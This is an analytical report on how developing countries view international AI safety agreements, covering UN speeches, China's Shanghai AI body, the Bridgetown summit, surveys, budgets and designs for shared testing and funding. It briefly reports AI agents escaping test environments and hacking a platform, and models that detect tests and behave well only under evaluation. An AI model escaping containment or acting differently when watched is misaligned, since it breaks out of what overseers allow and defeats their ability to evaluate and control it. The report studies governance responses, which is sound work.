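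On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has therefore publicly rejected what any developing country would be requesting if it asked for a global institution.

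Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected statements from eleven governments, nine of them from developing countries. The collection shows how far apart the governments' views are, but not how common each view is, because they chose interesting statements rather than a representative sample.

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was among the clearest supporters of binding rules. He said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and asked for a UN convention on AI. Three days after South Africa signed the Call for Control, its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules".

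Several governments supported oversight with conditions, or spoke mainly about the conditions. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned of gatekeeping. Mottley of Barbados said AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Dar was worried about what a safety agreement would do and Mottley about who would write it, so a single concession would not satisfy both. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo spoke mostly about the technology gap. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide."

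Nigeria and Argentina objected to making risk the starting point for AI policy, but for different reasons. Nigeria's Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading a statement from President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged the dangers of AI, including its use in war, but weighed them against its possible benefits for health, farming and schools. Argentina's Javier Milei objected more from distrust of regulators than from fear of missing out on AI's benefits. He argued that state control of innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and promised not to regulate in advance.

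Nigeria's position is harder to interpret. Tinubu was already president when his government backed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement. He may have changed his mind as talk of slowing AI grew, or the earlier statements may have required too little of Nigeria for its support to reflect a firm view. Either way, a signature is not reliable evidence of a country's policy.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each country's right to build its own models, which he described as "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." He neither criticized nor requested safety rules. A government that expects to become a developer has reason to avoid committing itself either way, as Brazil did on biosafety once it had an industry to protect.

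These speakers wanted more AI on better terms. None of them asked for a right to keep it out of their countries, the kind of right African negotiators had fought for in the biosafety talks.

### China's rival organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. They came from ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China had proposed the body a year earlier, and no country had formally announced its membership until the signing.

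Ten African governments signed in Shanghai to found the organization, compared with two that signed the Call for Control at its launch. Brazil also signed, though it was not on the Call's first list. The organization is not a safety agreement, and its members have so far accepted no limits on their AI. China describes its purpose as cooperation and global governance, which could cover anything from training courses to technical standards.

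China's appeal to these governments is fairly easy to understand. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that differences in development and priorities block cooperation. Their report for the World Internet Conference, a body that China launched, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, proposes a UN-centred system and criticizes export controls as "technological blockades". A country on an American chip list will probably like that argument whatever it thinks of Beijing. China has since proposed export controls of its own, which weakens the argument.

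The 29 countries that signed the Shanghai agreement should not be counted as a Chinese bloc. Governments that sign in Shanghai can still sign in Paris, and Kazakhstan and Singapore have long dealt with both sides on trade. About 44 African countries signed neither the Shanghai agreement nor the Call for Control at its launch.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Xinhua dispatch *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Mottley told them that safety and inclusion belong together, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

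Her most specific demands came in a public conversation with Guterres. She agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank's systems, allAfrica reported. In the same conversation, she asked for the buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency.

The first demand revives the fight over liability that African negotiators lost in 2000. The second is closer to the Protocol's consent rule. It would let a small state end a supply it had already accepted, so it would not need to judge the risk correctly at the start. That suits a government with few experts better than a 270-day review does.

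Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, however, so a company could reject its terms and lose little revenue. Mottley's position still counters the idea that small states only want access, because she also asked for the means to refuse it.

Much of the summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, concerns capacity. It urges governments, companies and funders to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. Participants also asked for shared regional pools of computing power and, according to Mottley, support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

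European officials saw their own ideas in the summit, and Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said it had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Guterres told reporters that models must not develop faster than people's ability to control their safety, and that AI must reduce inequality. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a video message that AI was in some ways advancing faster than safety but needed to spread faster in the Global South, and few governments at the UN would have disagreed with either point.

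### What the public thinks

Public concern about AI varies widely within both North and South, contrary to the common picture of a worried North and an eager South. In *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19 percent in India and 16 percent in South Korea.

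Ipsos found a clearer split in its 2024 AI Monitor. In China, 83 percent of respondents said products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos runs its surveys online, so its respondents in Indonesia or Thailand are more urban, educated and connected than the general population, and probably more enthusiastic about AI.

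*Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses an older poll of 142 countries, including many more poor ones. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49 percent of respondents expected AI to do mostly harm over the following twenty years, slightly more than in North America, compared with 11 percent in East Asia. The interviews date from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, so respondents may have been thinking of robots and lost jobs.

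None of these surveys asked about loss of control or support for a treaty. Many respondents also knew little about AI. Only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about it, compared with roughly half in Germany and Japan. Views based on so little information can change quickly after an accident, as European views of GM food did.

Pew also found that 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to do so, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. An agreement that sent Indian users' safety questions to a foreign inspector would start with less public support in India than one that gave some of the work to Indian officials.

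Governments don't simply follow public opinion on AI. Brazil's public is among the most worried, yet its government signed in Shanghai before it signed any call for control of frontier models.

### Laws and budgets

A few developing countries have passed AI laws. Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026, and Vietnam's, passed in December 2025, took effect in March 2026. Both sort AI systems by risk and place stricter duties on the riskier ones. They mainly regulate how people and companies use AI inside the country, and in practice could not be enforced against a model that escaped from an American laboratory.

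The signatories of the Call for Control were at different stages of regulating AI at home. Kazakhstan had an AI law, Kenya had a draft bill, and South Africa had published a policy framework in 2024. Companies therefore could not tell from the African governments' signatures what they would have to do in Kenya or South Africa.

Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but more than a year later the lower house had still not voted on it. Debate over the bill has been as much about copyright and the burden on business as about dangerous models. India's IT ministry has preferred guidelines to a new law.

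India and Brazil have each set aside less than half of one percent of their national AI programs' budgets for safety or governance. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) for the five-year IndiaAI Mission, with 44 percent for computing power and 0.2 percent, around $2.5 million, for "safe and trusted AI". Brazil's national AI plan, announced that July, came to about R$23 billion, of which roughly R$103 million was for regulation and governance.

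These shares can mislead because chips cost much more than regulators, so even a government devoted to safety would spend most of an AI budget on hardware. Other agencies also pay for some safety work, and India set up an AI safety institute in 2025 that draws on its universities. But India's $2.5 million for safety over five years is only half a million dollars a year for a country of 1.4 billion people. Biosafety has received similarly small shares of funding in Uganda and Mauritius.

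Rich governments also spend far more on AI than on making it safe. Developing countries differ in that most can't fall back on a domestic company's safety team or a nearby regulator that can demand answers from the AI developer.

### How the six predictions have fared

Few developing countries were early supporters of the Call for Control or the Paris Call, although the biosafety record suggested that many would sign an AI safety agreement. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control were low- or middle-income, and Sierra Leone was the only such country on the Paris Call's first full list. The prediction was based on a treaty that nearly all countries had negotiated. Neither call was such a treaty, so the prediction may hold only where governments help to write the text. The biosafety record also suggested that few developing countries would carry out duties that need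 their own staff. That is untested because no AI safety text yet gives importing governments any duties, but India's tiny safety budget and Kenya's unfinished bill suggest it will hold.

Governments objected more to losing access than to safety testing, at least in speeches. Pakistan made this point directly, Bangladesh and Congo made it indirectly, and Kenya and South Africa endorsed mandatory testing. Nigeria and Argentina are partial exceptions because they attacked the whole approach of regulating risk first. No government has yet had to choose between access and testing, because no market-access condition is in force. A government that approves of testing in a speech may reconsider if a test keeps a new model out of its hospitals for a year.

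The prediction that some of the hardest fights would take place inside countries can't be checked, because there is no agreement to pass into law. Brazil's stalled bill, over which the Senate, the lower house, publishers and technology companies disagree, looks like an early case, but it began as a domestic project and would probably have stalled even without any summit. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws smoothly, but they are poor tests because their parliaments seldom block a government.

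Evidence on informal use comes from Italy, a rich country. When its privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in spring 2023, the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, according to David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Interest in tools for getting around the block rose at the same time. This supports the mechanism behind the prediction, that people get around restrictions on useful things. It does not test the prediction itself, which was about open-weight models in developing countries. No developing country seems to have banned a popular open-weight model on safety grounds.

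Money and an equal vote were expected to raise acceptance, mainly among countries whose cooperation others need. The prediction about voting has some support. In the UN system, where each country has one vote, 117 countries voted for the General Assembly's scientific panel, and the UN dialogue drew 111 newcomers. The effect of money is untested because nobody has yet offered a large fund in return for accepting safety rules.

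The argument about leverage seems right, which does not help poor countries. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, made without the rest of the UN. Congo and South Africa seem to have understood the problem, since both linked AI to their minerals, which chipmakers and data center builders need. Cobalt might give Congo the kind of bargaining position that refrigerators gave India over ozone, but so far the idea has appeared only in a line of a speech.

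The last prediction was that small countries' laws would follow their largest export market while their purchases followed price. Kenya's and Ethiopia's draft bills, modeled on Europe's approach, still fit the first part. Vietnam does not, because it sorts AI by risk much as the EU does but exports the most to the United States. However, the prediction applied only loosely to large countries like Vietnam. Vietnamese officials may have copied Europe because it had a finished law to copy, in which case the available text mattered more than trade. The evidence on purchases is still limited to a few cases, such as Uganda's Sunflower language model.

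## Which terms would make an AI safety agreement easier to accept?

Steady funding for staff, shared testing and a real vote would probably do the most to make an AI safety agreement acceptable in developing countries. Wider access to AI would also be popular, but it is harder to reconcile with safety. Trade penalties could get countries to sign quickly, but without much commitment.

### A fund that pays for staff

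In 2025 Guterres asked the General Assembly to consider a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) puts the fund's initial size at $1 billion to $3 billion, all from voluntary contributions. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level of skills, computing power, data and usable models. It would also help them write national AI strategies, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. In February 2026 Guterres named $3 billion as the target, according to UN News (2026). The fund was still a proposal in November.

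Funding of $1 billion to $3 billion would be large by the standards of biosafety aid. The UN counts 92 countries as least developed, landlocked or small island states. Split equally among them, $1 billion would give each about $11 million, and $3 billion would give each about $33 million. UNEP's program for drafting biosafety frameworks spent an average of $137,000 inside each participating country.

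The design of the AI fund the UN suggests is more worrying than its size. The fund would be time-limited, award grants for specific proposals and have an exit strategy. Biosafety aid worked in much the same way, and the results were poor once the projects ended. An AI fund would need renewable grants, like the ozone fund's, that could pay for a few permanent posts in each country for as long as the agreement required the work.

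The UN also suggests paying countries for reaching targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. AI capacity is harder to count than patients treated. The UN praises a German training program by reporting that over 87 percent of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". UNEP's biosafety program would have scored well on a similar measure, because most countries finished a draft. Better targets would be a published test of a system that the government uses, or a documented response to a real incident.

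The fund would train officials to write AI rules, but the UN's list of basic capacities leaves out testing. Negotiators would have to add testing to the list and tie the fund's money to the agreement. The ozone treaty's clause linking compliance to aid would be a good model.

Donors may not pay. Governments cut the ozone fund's budget in 2026, and the United States has closed its aid agency. The UN therefore suggests that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Its model is the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and other governments made that charge compulsory, and a fund that relies on donations could end up nearly empty, like the Cali Fund. A safety agreement does not need the whole $3 billion, though. A smaller fund that paid only for the duties in the agreement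 would be easier to fill.

### Access without spreading dangerous capability

AI benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI to other countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three forms: sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to models, and sharing profits.

The Bridgetown summit's proposal for regional pools of AI chips falls under resources. Governments, companies and philanthropies would together give countries a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reported. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) explain that pooling saves countries much more on training a model, which costs the same however many people later use it, than on running one, which costs more as the number of users grows.

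That paper is about mid-sized economies that want to build frontier models together. It estimates that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, far more than any pool in the Caribbean or West Africa could afford. A regional pool could instead adapt open-weight models to local languages and run safety tests. Universities need a lot of computing for such jobs, but only occasionally, so buying their own chips would be wasteful.

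A pool also needs a host that the other members trust. Regional biosafety projects often failed because no neighbour would pay for an office it did not control. Members would need written rules on who gets time on the chips, and a guarantee that the host could not shut them out. American export controls could still stop the pool from buying new chips if its host were on a restricted list.

Some proposals offer countries access to models in return for accepting limits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests letting countries join a shared AI project and use its safe technology if they agree to stricter regulation or to restrict military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that many countries join a moratorium while a few take part in the most advanced research, and that all members share the benefits.

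The nuclear precedent for this kind of bargain is mixed, because suppliers later narrowed the access they had promised and some technical help may have encouraged weapons programs. AI raises a similar worry, since a model that helps a laboratory design vaccines might also help someone design a pathogen.

An agreement's appeal depends a lot on the form of access it offers. Online access is safer than open weights because the company can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer. It would also meet many of health ministries' needs, since they mostly need a model's answers. The drawback is that the supplier's government can also cut off access, as the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

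In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives AI's benefits. A general promise of access would therefore do little for a country that fell out with its supplier. Binding contracts, like those in the pandemic flu framework, would be firmer. AI companies could agree to reserve capacity for poorer members and to give notice before withdrawing a service, except in an emergency. A government could still order a company to break such a contract, but it would have to do so openly.

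### Duties that depend on what a country hosts

The Cartagena Protocol imposed much the same legal duties on Brazil and Bhutan. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and few of them called the treaty illegitimate.

An AI agreement could give countries different duties depending on their role. The UN already sorts countries into five levels, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". A country at the lowest level might only name an office to receive incident warnings. One that uses AI widely in public services might also test the systems it buys. Licensing duties would apply only to countries that host large data centers.

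One speaker at a United Nations meeting argued that countries should be able to phase in rules as their institutions grow, as long as they all use compatible terms for risks, tests and incidents. Compatible terms are a sensible minimum, because a warning from Kenya is of little use in Peru if the two governments classify incidents differently.

Some proposals phase in the whole agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes gradual steps toward halting AI development before systems can automate AI research. A developing country would need to know at the start what the last stage involves, since joining an early stage might commit it to years without better models.

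Grace periods like the ozone treaty's can also attract the activity that a treaty is meant to limit. An AI company might build its next data center wherever the rules were weakest. Negotiators could prevent this by applying the strictest duties to every data center above a set size from its first day, whether it was in Malawi or the United States. Countries without such data centers would lose nothing, but governments hoping to use light regulation to attract them would object.

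### Testing once and recognizing the result

The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models (Onmanorama, 2026), and few could develop it alone.

A model's ability to break into a computer or help with a biological weapon changes little from one country to another, so one center could test for it on behalf of many governments. A medical chatbot has more need of local testing because its performance depends more on local language and use. Biosafety regulators could have divided their reviews of GM crops between shared and local testing in the same way.

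Local tests can also protect people elsewhere. Users can get around a model's safeguards more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN staff network's summary of the panel's work. Anyone who can translate a request could exploit that weakness from anywhere, so rich countries have a selfish reason to help pay for test questions that native speakers write.

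Research groups have begun some of this work. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, brings together organizations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for its first year:

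- tests of how models perform in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidelines for governments buying AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools that give health information

At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that translation is not enough. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss an emergency. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on about 50 of them.

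The network has no legal authority, so its tests will matter only if governments and companies use them. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads one of the network's founding partners at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, pointed out that several similar networks were starting at once, including in Africa and China. Biosafety donors had the same problem when they paid for training programs that duplicated one another.

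Governments also need a way to use one another's results. WHO's work on medicines is a good precedent. It assesses the quality and safety of certain medicines and shares its findings with national regulators, who can rely on them but still make their own decisions. An AI agreement could similarly ask members to accept a shared center's evidence while letting each decide whether to approve a model.

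Eastern and southern African countries agreed in 2014 to review GM crops jointly, but then kept doing their own reviews. A similar agreement on AI might work better, because those countries disagreed about whether they wanted GM crops at all, while few governments want to keep AI out altogether.

Any test center would depend on the access developers gave it. The UN panel found that governments mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share, and that some models can detect when they are being tested, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. A center that represented 50 countries could demand better access than one ministry could, but it would be no better than any other laboratory at catching a model that behaves well only during tests.

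### What 50 countries would save

Nobody seems to have published the cost of such a center, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose 50 developing countries want to test four new frontier models a year.

If countries work separately, each needs $1.5 million a year to cover ten specialists at $120,000 each and $300,000 for computing and other costs. Each also spends $50,000 per model on tests in its own languages.

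If the countries work together, one center employs 40 specialists at $150,000 each and spends $4 million on computing and other costs, for a total of $10 million. Each country still pays for its own language tests and spends $100,000 a year on officials who read the center's results and act on them.

| Annual cost | 50 separate offices | One shared center |
|---|---|---|
| General testing | $75 million | $10 million |
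| Officials who act on shared results | Included above | $5 million |
| Language tests for four models | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$85 million** | **$25 million** |
| Total per model | $21.25 million | $6.25 million |
| Per country, per model | $425,000 | $125,000 |

Sharing a center would save $60 million a year, or about 70 percent. Separate offices would be as cheap only if the center cost $70 million a year, so the result does not depend much on its exact price. Countries that share a language, such as Swahili or Spanish, could save more by also sharing tests in that language.

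Staff may be a bigger constraint than money. Separate offices would need 500 specialists, and AI companies would compete to hire them. Most of the 50 countries would probably never open an office, so their realistic choice is between a shared center and no test.

The shared arrangement would cost $100 million over four years, a tenth of the smaller version of the Global Fund. Three-fifths of the money would go to work inside the member countries, so a donor that paid only for the center would leave most of the cost uncovered.

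### A small group first, or everyone at once?

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* argues for starting with a small group. A core track on the safety of advanced AI would include leading AI companies and countries chosen for criteria such as their AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation. Other countries would join a second track on AI's public benefits. The core members would set the safety agenda and choose summit hosts from among themselves.

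Only a few governments have legal power over the companies that build the strongest models, and an agreement without those governments would not restrain those companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Nearly every country took part in the biosafety talks, but the largest exporters still stayed out of the resulting agreement.

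But the plan would give most developing countries no say over the safety rules and send them to discuss benefits instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that a club of technologically advanced states risks deepening global inequality, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says narrow coalitions can act faster but warns that dissatisfied countries may create rival institutions. Ten African governments have since helped to found China's AI organization in Shanghai.

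The ozone treaty could be a model for a compromise between these positions. It began with a few dozen signatories, who later rewrote the terms to bring in India and China. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never removed its unequal terms, and Brazil still objects to them. A small first group of countries would probably meet less resistance if it limited only its own AI developers and opened the agreement to everyone by a fixed date. New members would also need a vote on changes, perhaps with separate majorities required among countries that develop AI and countries that use it, as the ozone fund requires among rich and poor countries.

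Powerful members might fear that newcomers would weaken the rules. They could reduce that risk by keeping existing safety limits in force until a majority of each group agreed to a change. This double majority would also protect developing countries from sudden new duties.

An agreement could let governments vote on what the center tests and who sits on its board, but it should leave the findings to the center's scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need scientific assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need to be free from political influence.

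A seat in the negotiations is also of little use to a country that cannot afford to send a delegation. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and her co-author Finlay (2026) propose a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. The fund would cost little compared with computing pools, and it would help governments while they could still change the text.

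### Trade conditions

Negotiators could skip much of this and threaten to restrict trade instead, as Macron and Trager and colleagues have proposed in different ways.

Grey-listing shows that such pressure can change laws quickly, but governments may comply mainly to protect their reputation. A country could pass an AI law for the same reason and earn its certificate without testing any AI systems. Certifiers could also check enforcement, but they would then penalize countries for lacking the staff that biosafety aid failed to provide.

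The ozone treaty combined its trade ban with money, which is probably why its members resented the ban less. An AI agreement could similarly delay any trade penalty until a country had received the promised help, and exempt hospitals and other essential services. This would remove pressure to comply, as some supporters of strict rules would point out, but that would matter little in a country that only uses AI, because such a country creates little of the danger. Negotiators could keep the toughest conditions for developers and countries that host large data centers.

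Buyers can set trade conditions too. Barbados is too small to make a company accept Mottley's demand for a cut-off switch, but 50 governments buying together might succeed. Bulk contracts for vaccines, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites as a model, have given poorer countries such bargaining power. A joint contract for AI could require a cut-off switch, warning before a shutdown, and test results in the buyers' languages. At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and losing a contract with 50 governments would be such a penalty.

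### Trade-offs that no design removes

A handful of governments could agree on limits faster than 190, and a dangerous model might appear before the larger group finishes. Clear dates and funding for delegations would shorten the wait for a wider agreement, but governments that join late will still accept choices that others made.

Any form of access to AI leaves someone with a power that others may fear. For example, a supplier's government could cut off a hospital, or a criminal could misuse a copy of the model's weights.

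Governments face a similar choice over shared testing. A government that keeps the power to make the final decision can ban a useful system on weak evidence, as Kenya's cabinet did with GM food in 2012. If it gives up that power, it may have to allow a system its citizens distrust, and its officials will have trouble defending a decision they did not make.

The hardest conflict is over whether poorer countries' duties should depend on donor funding. If these countries must meet their duties whether or not donors pay, they take the blame when donors break their promises. If their duties lapse when the money runs short, donors can weaken the agreement by giving less. Excusing a late report from a country with 64 chips would do little harm, but a country that hosts one of the world's largest data centers would have to meet its duties with or without a grant, because excusing it could leave a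 dangerous training run unmonitored.
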